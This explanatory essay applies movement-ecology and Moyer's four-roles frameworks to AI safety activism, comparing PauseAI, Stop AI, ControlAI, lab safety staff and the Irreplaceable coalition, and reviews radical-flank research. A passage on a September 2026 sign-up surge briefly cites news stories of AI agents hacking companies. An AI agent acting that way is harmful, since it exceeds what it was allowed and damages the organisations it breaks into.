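# Movement ecology in AI safety: how activists, policy groups and lab staff complement or obstruct one another

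## What movement ecology says and where it comes from

Movement ecology is a framework for understanding how the different groups in a social movement depend on one another. The Ayni Institute, a US organization that trains organizers, developed it in the 2010s, mainly for people campaigning on immigration, climate and criminal justice. It starts from the observation that groups have different theories of change, or beliefs about which actions lead to the change they want. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, includes protesters who want development halted, policy groups that draft rules, and safety researchers employed by the companies building the systems. Their goals overlap, but many of them think poorly of each other's methods.

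Ayni built the framework for such quarrels. In the email that launched its explainer video, the institute's founder, Carlos Saavedra, wrote that movements fragment when groups believe their own way is the only way. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Social Movement Ecology*, written after an Ayni training, distinguishes two forms of this attitude. One is dogmatism, the insistence that change happens by a single route. The other is more polite, as when an insider tells protesters to go ahead but privately assumes that people with access to government will bring about the change alone.

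### Ayni's five approaches

Ayni's early material describes three broad approaches: personal transformation, alternative institutions, and changing dominant institutions such as governments and corporations. It divides the third into inside game, structure organizing and mass protest. Mark and Paul Engler, writers who developed the scheme with Saavedra, later listed these three alongside the first two as five separate approaches. The definitions below follow the Englers' *It's going to take multiple strategies to win under Trump 2.0*.

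**Inside game** means working through established channels: lobbying, elections and lawsuits. Its strengths are that it produces laws and court rulings and that the US public accepts it more readily than any other method. Its weakness is that it depends on access. James Hayes of Ohio Voice, a civic engagement group, told Engler and Engler that organizations in Ohio had come to rely on inside work, which stopped getting results once gerrymandering made the legislature so hard to influence.

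**Structure organizing** builds lasting member organizations, such as unions or local chapters, that can bargain or vote together. It brings steady money, trained leaders and leverage, but also a lot of caution. In training videos summarized in The Ecologist's *Movement power*, Saavedra and Paul Engler argue that such organizations fear escalation because they have contracts, jobs and political friendships to lose. They also fear newcomers, since 200 recruits can outvote 100 existing members. Saavedra gives the example of the 2006 immigrant rights march of 1.2 million people in Los Angeles. According to Saavedra, prominent labor and human rights leaders saw no new union members coming from the march and asked why anyone should keep it going.

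**Mass protest** uses large demonstrations and escalating civil resistance to shift public opinion, so that politicians will consider what they previously ruled out. It works quickly and is open to people with little money or standing, but it also loses momentum quickly, and its organizers can lose control of it. Paul Engler recalls a protest in Quebec City against a free trade agreement for the Americas, where some demonstrators threw Molotov cocktails and many of the unions and churches in the coalition pulled out.

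**Alternative institutions** are worker co-ops, credit unions, community farms and radical schools, run on the values their members want the rest of society to adopt. In a passage from their 2016 book *This Is an Uprising*, excerpted on the blog Progress Pond, the Englers credit countercultural communities with preserving a movement's values and nurturing the dissidents who begin the next revolt. But these communities often develop a private language and style that put outsiders off. Saavedra and Paul Engler think the communes of the 1960s did nothing to raise support for the antiwar movement.

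**Personal transformation** covers service, education, therapy and spiritual practice, on the theory that society improves as individual lives do. It helps people now, whether or not a campaign succeeds, but it can leave the cause of their problems in place. DePaul University's *Four Roles in Social Change* gives the example of job training that helps some applicants beat others to the same scarce jobs.

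Ayni sorts groups by how they expect change to come about. People often paraphrase its categories as "radical, moderate, insider and service groups", but "radical" and "moderate" describe how far a group's demands or tactics go, and a lobbyist can make more drastic demands than a protester. The paraphrase also omits structure organizing and alternative institutions, and adds the idea that a movement needs radicals as such. Whether a radical group helps or harms its moderate allies, known as the radical flank effect, is a separate empirical question.

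### Moyer's four roles and Lakey's version

PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, draws on an older scheme that covers much of the same ground. Bill Moyer, an organizer on Martin Luther King Jr.'s national staff and later a leader in the US anti-nuclear movement, devised the scheme. In *The Four Roles of Social Activism*, he writes that each of the four roles has an effective and an ineffective form.

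- The **citizen** speaks for values that most of the public already holds, which protects the movement from charges of extremism. Moyer's examples are King and Nelson Mandela. Played badly, the role produces naive people who take official policy at its word, or super-patriots who obey automatically.
- The **reformer** uses courts, legislatures and lobbying to turn the movement's aims into law, then watches that officials enforce it. The bad version settles for minor reforms and comes to identify more with officials than with the grassroots.
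- The **rebel** says no in public, through nonviolent direct action with a strategy behind it. The bad version is angry, isolated and certain of its own moral superiority, and will use any means. Moyer remarks that such a rebel behaves much like an agent provocateur.
- The **change agent** educates and organizes the majority of the public for the long haul. The failures here are utopian visions cut off from practical politics, tunnel vision about a single issue, and neglect of activists' personal needs.

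George Lakey, an organizer who knew Moyer, renamed three of the roles with Moyer's permission. In Waging Nonviolence's *What role were you born to play in social change?* (2016), the reformer becomes the advocate, the change agent becomes the organizer, and the citizen becomes the helper, while the rebel keeps its name. Changing the citizen to the helper also alters the role, although Lakey presents the changes as sharpening the names. Moyer's citizen reassures the public that the movement shares its values, whereas Lakey's helper weatherizes houses and teaches people to write résumés, and someone could do either without doing the other.

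| Ayni's approach | Moyer's role | Lakey's role | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside game | Reformer | Advocate | Closely |
| Structure organizing | Change agent | Organizer | Mostly; Moyer's change agent also educates the general public |
| Mass protest | Rebel | Rebel | Partly; a rebel group can be small, while mass protest needs numbers |
| Alternative institutions | None | Helper, in part | Weakly; Lakey's helper may start a solar co-op |
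| Personal transformation | None | Helper | For service, but not for spiritual practice |
| None | Citizen | Helper, in name | Poorly; the citizen is a way of appearing to the public |

Moyer's scheme includes a standard of conduct and a timeline, both of which Ayni's list of approaches lacks. The standard lets people criticize how a reformer works without rejecting reform itself. The timeline divides a successful movement's life into eight stages, from business as usual through "take off" to success and moving on, so a role can be useful to the movement but unsuited to its current stage. A chart that the Ulex Project (2021) adapted from Moyer plots participation by each role across the stages.

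### The civil rights movement as an example

The US civil rights movement shows how these categories apply and where they fit poorly. The lawyers who won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, played the inside game. Local organizers in the tradition of Ella Baker, who developed leaders through individual relationships, did structure organizing. The 1963 Birmingham campaign was mass protest.

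Citizenship schools are harder to place. From 1957 they taught Black adults in the South to read and write so that they could pass the literacy tests that kept them off the voter rolls. They fit under personal transformation because they educated adults, but also under alternative institutions because activists ran them outside the official school system. Their graduates then registered to vote, which contributed to the inside game.

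Whole organizations are also hard to classify, because the categories fit activities better than they fit organizations. A chart in Movement Metrics Research's *Changing dominant institutions*, adapted from an Ayni-linked training guide, lists the NAACP under structure organizing because it was a durable membership body, although it is at least as famous for its lawsuits. The same chart lists King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference under mass protest, while the University of San Francisco's *Different Roles of Activists*, a handout on Moyer's roles, assigns it to citizen and reformer. Both placements are defensible, since the organization marched and also pressed for legislation. Anyone mapping a movement should expect to list some organizations in two categories.

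These groups also did not get along especially well. King's organization and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee argued heatedly over whether to mobilize crowds or organize communities. The Ayni Institute's *What is Social Movement Ecology?* calls the collaboration among unions, politicians, mainstream advocacy groups, the Johnson administration and the movement "rare and temporary".

### Three claims and the evidence for each

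Movement ecology bundles together a description, a causal claim and some advice. A person can accept one and doubt the others.

Movement ecology's descriptive claim is that movements contain groups of these types. The evidence is historical examples and the experience of organizers, who find that they can sort the groups around them once they learn the categories. Dawn Harrington, who runs Free Hearts, a Tennessee organization led by women affected by the prison system, told Engler and Engler that her group goes through the whole state this way, asking which theories of change are present and where the gaps are. This is decent evidence that the categories are useful, but weaker evidence that there are exactly five.

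The causal claim is that movements succeed more when the different types are present and working together. Friends of the Earth Ireland drew a stronger lesson from the Ayni training, that all five types are necessary and none is sufficient. Lakey reports that Moyer thought the record clearly showed all four roles in successful movements. Even if it does, that does little to establish the causal claim without examining failed movements, which may also have had all four.

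The fullest argument, Engler and Engler's *Gandhi's Strategy for Success*, relies on one country. It traces how three kinds of activity strengthened one another in India's independence movement. The roughly 80 marchers who set out with Gandhi on the Salt March of 1930 came from his ashram, a religious community whose discipline had prepared them for prison and beatings. The Indian National Congress, the movement's permanent organization, adopted the civil disobedience campaigns as official policy and let them use its name and local offices. The campaigns brought Congress a large number of new members in 1920–22 and extended its reach from the cities into the countryside. A spinners' association, which employed more than 350,000 people by 1942, won Congress the loyalty of villages that had earned income from the association's work.

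This is a persuasive account of how groups can help one another, but it doesn't prove that the combination caused the victory, and the Englers acknowledge some of the reasons. Many scholars give more weight to Britain's exhaustion after the Second World War. The alliance also depended heavily on Gandhi himself and had broken up by independence. Gandhi's political heir, Jawaharlal Nehru, and spiritual heir, Vinoba Bhave, first met after Gandhi's assassination. And because the case covers only three approaches, it cannot show that a movement needs five.

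Scholars of social movements disagree about whether a mixture of approaches works best. The Forge, a journal for organizers, contrasts the political scientist Frances Fox Piven, who credits disruption from outside for movements' success, with Daniel Schlozman, who thinks US movements do best when they embed themselves in a political party. If either is mostly right, a funder should concentrate its money on one approach rather than spread it across several.

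The advice is to respect groups with other theories of change and cooperate with them where possible. Engler and Engler still want each organization to choose one approach and get good at it, and Lakey's rebel group tells its allies to do what they are best at while it cheers them on. The evidence is testimony, and some of it is mixed. Harrington's group used to attribute its conflicts with other organizations to personal dislike, but learned to see them as clashes between theories of change. It then tried to build a statewide coalition spanning all of those theories. This bred resentment when some members did less of the work than others, and only the improved communication lasted.

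Hayes credits the framework with easing relations between Equality Ohio, an established LGBTQ organization, and more radical groups, and thinks the resulting pressure helped win a governor's veto of an anti-trans bill. Ohio's legislature overrode the veto in January 2024. In New Jersey, organizers who had failed for years to win driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants invited a protest group to join them, staged a 300-mile march and won their law in December 2019, but the state had also changed governors in the meantime. Such testimony can show that people found the framework helpful, but it can't separate the framework's effect from other causes.

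Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving and also a major funder of AI safety, recommended $110,000 for the Ayni Institute to develop and run a movement ecology training. Chloe Cockburn, Open Philanthropy's program officer for criminal justice reform, had attended an Ayni training and was impressed by it. She believed that the lack of shared language and coordination among reform groups would limit what they achieved. The analysis behind the course drew on history, organizers' experience and lessons from movements abroad, and the grantmaker listed as one risk that further work might not make the model more useful. Ayni's *Movement Ecology Proposal Outline* describes a plan for a gathering of 30 practitioners, then months of support for three groups, then a second meeting to measure how they had implemented the model. This would measure uptake but not whether the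 groups won more, which is much harder to determine.

### The trouble with the metaphor

The most careful criticism is Benjamin Case's *Social Movement Ecology and Its Implications* (*Berkeley Journal of Sociology*, 2018), which finds three problems with treating a movement as an ecosystem.

The first problem is boundaries. A biologist studies whatever lives in the forest, but deciding which groups count as part of a movement requires a view about where the movement is going. The second is agency. Organisms survive or die in an environment, while activists exist to change theirs, and a group that closes down because it won has not failed. The third is interaction. Healthy ecosystems contain predators and parasites, so a group that exploits its allies could claim to be playing its natural part. Case adds that the nastiest disputes tend to break out between similar groups, over matters such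 as violence, money or abuse. This is hard to reconcile with Paul Engler's estimate, quoted in The Ecologist, that as much as 80 percent of disagreements within movements come from the lack of a shared theory of change.

The best reply is that Ayni relies less on the metaphor than Case fears. Its early definition covers competition as well as cooperation, and its draft curriculum had a session on how groups hurt each other. Ayni also judges relations between groups by whether they create or hinder social change, which mostly answers the agency problem. The metaphor is also useful. One Earth Sangha's *The Ecology of Social Movements* points to redundancy, meaning that a movement with several approaches still has others when one fails. Harrington saw this in Tennessee, where organizing outside government continued after a hostile state government had shut down most inside work. Case also grants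 that the metaphor helps people see a movement as a whole.

The other two problems, boundaries and interaction, remain. Case's remedy for the boundary problem is an explicit shared ideology, by which Case means a radical left one. Members of a movement without that politics would still have to say what they are jointly trying to achieve, and in AI safety a protester and a company researcher might not give the same answer. On interaction, the five approaches offer no way to tell a group that is damaging the movement from one that is merely inconvenient to other groups. Moyer's lists of ineffective behavior come closer because they describe conduct that allies can observe, such as a lobbyist starting to side with officials or a rebel having no strategy beyond the next action.

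## Placing AI safety groups and lab staff in the framework

Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist who leads PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that AI safety was neglecting half of its available methods. People in the field worked almost entirely on the inside game, in research jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Elmore thought this had made sense while most people regarded AI risk as science fiction. After ChatGPT's release, 82 percent of US adults in an August 2023 poll wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately. Elmore concluded that the outside game, meaning pressure on institutions through protest, organizing and public campaigns, had become feasible and that hardly anyone was pursuing it.

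Elmore took the animal welfare movement as a model. The Humane League asks food companies to treat farm animals better, but it also holds protests. Direct Action Everywhere is more radical, and its members might break into a farm at night and film the conditions. Companies make welfare commitments more readily when the alternative looks worse. Elmore hoped for something similar in AI, where outside evaluators worried that companies would cut off their access to new models. Elmore suggested that if the public were angry enough, the companies might beg to be evaluated.

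That hope depends on radicals helping moderates, which is disputed. Another part of the comparison holds even if they don't. Effective altruists, who try to put money and careers where they will do the most good, came to animal welfare when it was short of people doing inside work, so they backed corporate campaigns. AI safety was short of people working from outside, so the same funder could sensibly pay for insiders in animal welfare and protesters in AI safety.

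### Four questions about each group

Elmore's picture is three years old, so a funder or volunteer needs a current one. Making one starts with recording what each group demands, what tactics it uses, whom it is trying to influence, and what it depends on for money and access. Only then should anyone assign the group a role and look for roles that nobody fills.

A group's demands and tactics need separate entries, because one can be drastic while the other is mild. Knowing what a group depends on helps to predict what it will avoid saying, since lobbyists need continued access to policymakers and company researchers need their salaries.

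### PauseAI's map of the field

Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, drew a map of this kind in 2026. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the post is an appeal for money. It uses Moyer's four roles, not Ayni's five approaches:

- **Citizens** are the people who understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Science communicators and worried experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio belong here too.
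- **Reformers** are policy groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which brief politicians and draft proposals.
- **The change agent** is PauseAI itself, which organizes concerned citizens into something politicians can see and count.
- **Rebels** are groups that build on general hostility to AI.

Da Rui and Fournes use the map to argue that AI safety work lacks public pressure on politicians. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk and more or less believes it, but does nothing. A better briefing wouldn't help, because she hasn't acted for the simple reason that no voter has ever written to her about it. They argue that a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major governments, a technical framework ready to use, and the capacity to turn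 a sudden crisis into political action. They leave elite agreement and the technical framework mostly to experts and policy groups, and assign the other three to PauseAI.

Da Rui and Fournes have thin evidence, but it has some value. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group and asked for more public support, though such a request can also be a politician's polite way to decline. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalls a politician's staff saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They reply that companies and governments have far stronger reasons to continue with AI than they had with the earlier technologies. This is plausible, and it means there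 are few close precedents for either view.

The table below applies the four questions to a wider set of groups and places each under one of Ayni's approaches.

| Group | Demand | Main tactics | Whom it tries to move | What it depends on | Closest Ayni approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty halting frontier AI | Local chapters, lawful protest, volunteer lobbying | Legislators, through voters | Volunteers and a few grants | Structure organizing |
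| Stop AI | No artificial general intelligence | Blockades, disrupting events | AI companies and other AI safety people | Members willing to risk arrest | Mass protest, without the numbers |
| ControlAI | Official recognition of extinction risk | Briefings, advertising | Legislators | Access to legislators | Inside game |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, a universities campaign | The UK government | Members, foundations, donors | Mass protest |
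| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development | Walkouts, a petition | The US Congress | Its partners' members | Mass protest |
| Lab safety staff | Varies by person | Research, internal argument | Their employer | A salary and access to models | Inside game, for some |

### Groups that fit badly

PauseAI says most people would guess it is a rebel because it protests. Da Rui and Fournes answer that its protests show how large and serious the constituency is and are not acts of defiance. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, described PauseAI as mainly an organizer of small protests outside company offices. PauseAI supporters complained in the comments about the label "anti-AI", and one insisted that the group opposes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Transformer added a note that the groups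 it covered do not all oppose every form of AI.

Both descriptions may have been fair when written. PauseAI changed its leadership in December 2025 and became a federation, with a charter and a brand license that headquarters can revoke. Its French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, which is structure organizing on a small scale. Its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, which is a reformer's work. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a way to achieve a pause without a mass constituency, by persuading one of the few companies that dominate the chip supply chain, such as Nvidia or TSMC, to stop. "Change agent" is a reasonable name for what PauseAI is trying to become, but it covers only part of what PauseAI does.

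PauseAI US needs its own entry. It is a separate organization that sends volunteers to congressional offices and publicly confronts people who take jobs at AI companies. Da Rui and Fournes dismiss the connection in one line, but one commenter replied that because the names are so similar, each group's conduct will reflect on the other, whatever their legal relationship.

**Stop AI** is a rebel under any scheme. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders started the group in 2024 because PauseAI would not let them break the law. Police arrested three members in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and one founder later joined a hunger strike. Da Rui and Fournes define rebels as groups that draw on general anti-AI feeling, which fits Stop AI poorly because it grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag and split from PauseAI over tactics. Stop AI also directs some of its protest at other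 people in AI safety. One protester shouted at an event with Bengio, who has done a great deal to publicize the danger. It is hard to see what strategy that served, and Moyer would count it against the group.

**ControlAI** is easier to place, because it avoids demonstrations and its best-known success is getting UK legislators to sign a statement on extinction risk. Transformer and PauseAI both classify it as an insider group. But it also buys striking advertising, including a blimp over the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Although it works inside government, it is not friendly to the rest of the field's establishment, and it has published criticism of Open Philanthropy, AI safety's main funder.

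### Lab safety staff

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* classes safety research at AI companies as inside game, alongside government and think-tank jobs. This is right for a researcher who argues for delaying a release or for tougher testing. But much safety work just makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. People who do only that may be doing useful work, but they aren't trying to change the company, so they belong with it on a map of the movement.

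Some activists would put all lab staff in that category. A PauseAI US employee, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, said it was morally wrong to join an AI company, even on the sales or design teams, and especially for people who think it might destroy humanity.

In September 2026, several current and former lab staff spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called for slowing down. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the sign-up page for a protest that October, displayed all three statements as evidence. In Moyer's terms, the three were filling the citizen role. Da Rui and Fournes likewise treat researchers who walk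 out over safety as a signal that helps build agreement among elites.

Lab staff don't all play the same role, so the four questions have to be asked of each person. The most revealing question is what someone asks of their employer. A researcher who has never pressed the company to do anything costly or unwelcome is not playing the inside game. Outsiders often can't tell who has, because internal arguments are mostly confidential, and this is one reason activists and researchers disagree so badly about what the researchers are doing.

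### Where the gaps are

A role missing from the AI safety movement matters when its absence explains why someone with power isn't acting. PauseAI has argued that the lack of mass membership has this effect. Hardly any AI safety group practices personal transformation, but nobody has shown that this holds back AI policy. Alternative institutions are nearly as scarce. The closest example is Pull The Plug's promise, in its *About Us*, to set up its own citizens' assembly if the UK government won't fund binding ones.

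Judging by PauseAI's figures, mass membership really is scarce. The group spent less than $600,000 in total between 2023 and mid-2026 while building a presence in more than 15 countries. Da Rui and Fournes estimate that it needs $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and about $3.5 million to expand on every front. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month, and they say that newcomers arrive faster than the organization can absorb them. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the money would build a large and effective movement in under two years. A funder should discount this forecast because it comes from the applicant and because PauseAI could not count participation in its campaigns until 2026.

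Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, surveyed the wider field for Social Change Lab, a UK group that studies protest movements. They found civil society's response to AI to be small, concentrated in rich countries, and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. Civic safety work received less than 0.1 percent of global AI funding. This figure shows how much less money campaigners have than industry, but not how AI safety donors divide their spending between inside and outside work.

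Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, also from Social Change Lab and published in June 2025, said that no mass movement existed. It listed a trigger event, such as a disaster that makes the danger vivid, among the missing ingredients. Something close to a trigger event happened in September 2026. PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had drawn two people, but Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands signed up to the group within days, after stories of AI agents hacking companies and the warnings from lab staff.

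Attendance at marches has grown much more slowly. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a London march on 28 February that it organized with Pull the Plug and others, and called it the largest AI safety protest yet. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands" at the same event. The lower figure is safer to use because organizers seldom undercount their own crowds.

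The best available figures for the latest marches are rough. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, a short item on a small news site, Mills (2026) reports around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a London march held by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on 5 December. Mills doesn't say who counted. If the figures are right, PauseAI's largest crowd roughly tripled in nine months. But even if everyone at the November rally had signed up in September, they would make up at most one in twenty of the September sign-ups, and signing up on a website takes much less commitment than joining an organization.

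In the US, activists from outside AI safety may be filling the gap. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched a nonprofit called Irreplaceable in August 2026. On 20 October it held a walkout for a freeze on AI development, with rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

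The coalition is more impressive than that crowd. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners, among them the union National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and the Women's March. Only a few, such as Evitable and Stop the AI Race, exist mainly to campaign about AI, and neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list. The union and some of the others have members who already pay dues and turn up to meetings, which AI safety lacks. They also bring other causes. Placards in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the walkout page lists lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage as concerns alongside extinction.

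This exposes a weakness in PauseAI's map, which classifies groups that build on general anger about AI as rebels, to be treated warily. Irreplaceable fits that definition, but it may be better placed than PauseAI to supply the constituency that PauseAI says is missing.

### Which harms bring people in

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the movement to achieve its goals. The best evidence on how to recruit one is a preregistered randomized trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index out of 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index was scaled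 to the highest-scoring harm, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a separate message test with 1,063 respondents. Extinction again ranked last, in every demographic group, while jobs and harm to children ranked first. The top of the ranking differs from the other study's, so campaigners should be more confident about which messages fail to move the general public than about which succeed.

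The September surge seems to contradict both, since people joined PauseAI UK in response to warnings of extinction. There are two likely explanations. First, the news had made the danger concrete, with named insiders and real hacking incidents, in a way that reading material in a survey cannot. Second, tens of thousands of people are well under one percent of British adults. A message can have little effect on the average person and still recruit the committed minority that a young organization mostly needs, though it probably won't recruit a nurses' union.

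PauseAI has begun to recruit people through their concerns about harms other than catastrophe. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe, but new members may not come to share that second concern. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The federation's charter and revocable brand license are meant to keep chapters with such members on message, but they don't control what the members want.

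Message tests may also overstate how much the message matters. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their experience of organizing and their ties to others who were going. If AI is similar, the quickest way to build a mass membership is through organizations whose members already know one another. AI safety groups would then have to bargain with those organizations over a shared demand, because nurses and climate activists with a union or movement of their own have little reason to adopt PauseAI's position.

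## Judging whether a radical group helps or harms moderate ones

Elmore's hope that public anger would make AI companies welcome outside evaluators is a prediction about the radical flank effect. This effect is any change that a movement's radical flank, the part with more extreme demands or tactics, causes in the support, funding or success of the movement's moderate groups.

### Demands, tactics and outcomes

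A group can be radical in its demands, its tactics or both. PauseAI and Stop AI want much the same thing, but only Stop AI uses blockades. A group could also use radical tactics for a moderate demand, such as blocking a company's doors to get it to publish its safety tests.

A radical flank can also help with one outcome while hurting another. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) ask four questions about a disruptive campaign: whether it turned the public against the demand, whether it turned the public against the wider movement, whether it set back policy, and whether it brought repression. AI safety groups would also want to know how a campaign affected attention to the issue, moderates' funding, and moderates' access to officials and companies.

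Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and disrupted sports events to stop new oil and gas licences, had mixed results. Only 16 percent of the public viewed it favorably. Newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of the group. Public opinion moved against a licence ban that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, who were probably following their government. It had moved back by February 2025. Ministers also cited the group to justify tougher protest laws. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil did not set back climate policy, may have contributed to repression, and had an uncertain effect on the wider movement. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have belonged to other civil disobedience groups.

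### How a flank could affect moderates

The usual argument for a positive effect is that a lobbyist looks reasonable by **contrast** with people who vandalize buildings. This requires the audience to see the two as separate groups. If it doesn't, dislike of the radicals may spread to everyone on their side through **guilt by association**. Opponents have an incentive to encourage this, as when the Conservative energy secretary Grant Shapps called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

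In **agenda-setting**, disruption draws attention to an issue, and moderates with a proposal ready can use that attention whether or not anyone likes either group. A **bargaining threat** works on a few decision-makers, who concede something to moderates because dealing with the radicals looks worse. Elmore's prediction is of this kind. An opinion poll could miss this effect, since a company might give evaluators better access while the public's views stayed the same.

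### What the experiments found

The best evidence for contrast comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The experiments varied the first group's demands and tactics independently, while everyone read about the same peaceful second group.

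In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and heating or an end to all fossil fuel use within a year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the peaceful group averaged 73.15 on a 100-point scale when the first group's tactics were radical and 69.31 when they were moderate. This gain of 3.8 points is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the same relative size as in the animal rights experiment. Participants also rated the peaceful group's tactics as less radical, as the contrast explanation predicts. The radical group lost support, but support for climate policy did not fall.

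Radical demands made no reliable difference to support for the peaceful group in either experiment. If this carries over to AI, PauseAI's demand for a treaty will not by itself make ControlAI look more moderate to the public. The benefit from radical tactics may also be smaller when the group using them has radical demands. It was 5.1 points when that group's demands were moderate and 2.6 points when they were radical. The difference could be due to chance, but the smaller figure is the closer match for Stop AI.

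The design favored contrast, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. No politician or newspaper told them that the groups were really the same. Even so, the climate data showed slight guilt by association, though the positive effects outweighed it.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) seems to contradict this, although two of the three researchers also worked on the 2022 experiments. The abstract of an earlier version, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, describes three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property gained publicity but reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement.

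Both results can be true. The earlier experiments measured people's views of the movement whose members had behaved badly, while the 2022 experiments gave people a separate, peaceful group to prefer. Most people know that Friends of the Earth is distinct from Just Stop Oil, but far fewer could tell PauseAI from Stop AI. Someone who has heard of only one AI protest group has no moderate group to compare it with, so the discouraging result is more relevant to that person.

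Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the damage spreads beyond the activists. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which blockades and spray paint hurt the protesters' image but not support for the wider climate movement. A survey experiment by Joly likewise found that people disliked obstruction but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports lower support for both the movement and its policies. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, covered in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found both positive and negative flank effects.

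### What happened around real campaigns

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Ostarek and colleagues published the research in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

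The COP27 climate summit overlapped with the protests and could explain the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. The stronger evidence for the protests' effect is that support rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more. These people may simply have started following climate news that week. Social Change Lab replies that they would then have warmed to climate policy too, yet greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with greater support for climate policy. This is a fair reply, but the link between awareness and support for Friends of the Earth is weak. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points of support, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. Together these account for about 0.02 points, or a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The summit or something else must account for the rest.

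There were also signs of polarization. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policy among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who didn't.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in Germany, but it faded. The researchers used a language model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments for their stance toward Fridays for Future, which holds authorized demonstrations. They then compared how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked traffic, and coverage of Fridays for Future affected that stance. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future than the comparison predicted. So did comments at left-leaning outlets,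 while comments at right-leaning outlets became less favorable. Over longer periods the gains disappeared, and the left-leaning comments fell below the prediction. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but the fading is a reason to doubt that a gain measured a week after a protest will last.

Insulate Britain is the usual example of agenda-setting. It blocked major roads to demand home insulation, and the public disliked it. Berglund and colleagues accept that it increased attention to insulation. According to Transformer, more moderate groups then gained traction and policy changes followed, although Insulate Britain said it had failed. The claim about attention is better supported than the claim about policy, which depends on what the government would have done anyway.

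AI companies are in the news every day, so AI protesters need attention for a particular demand more than for the topic. That is hard to get, even for a group whose name suggests its demand. In a small survey in July 2023, 83 percent of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted.

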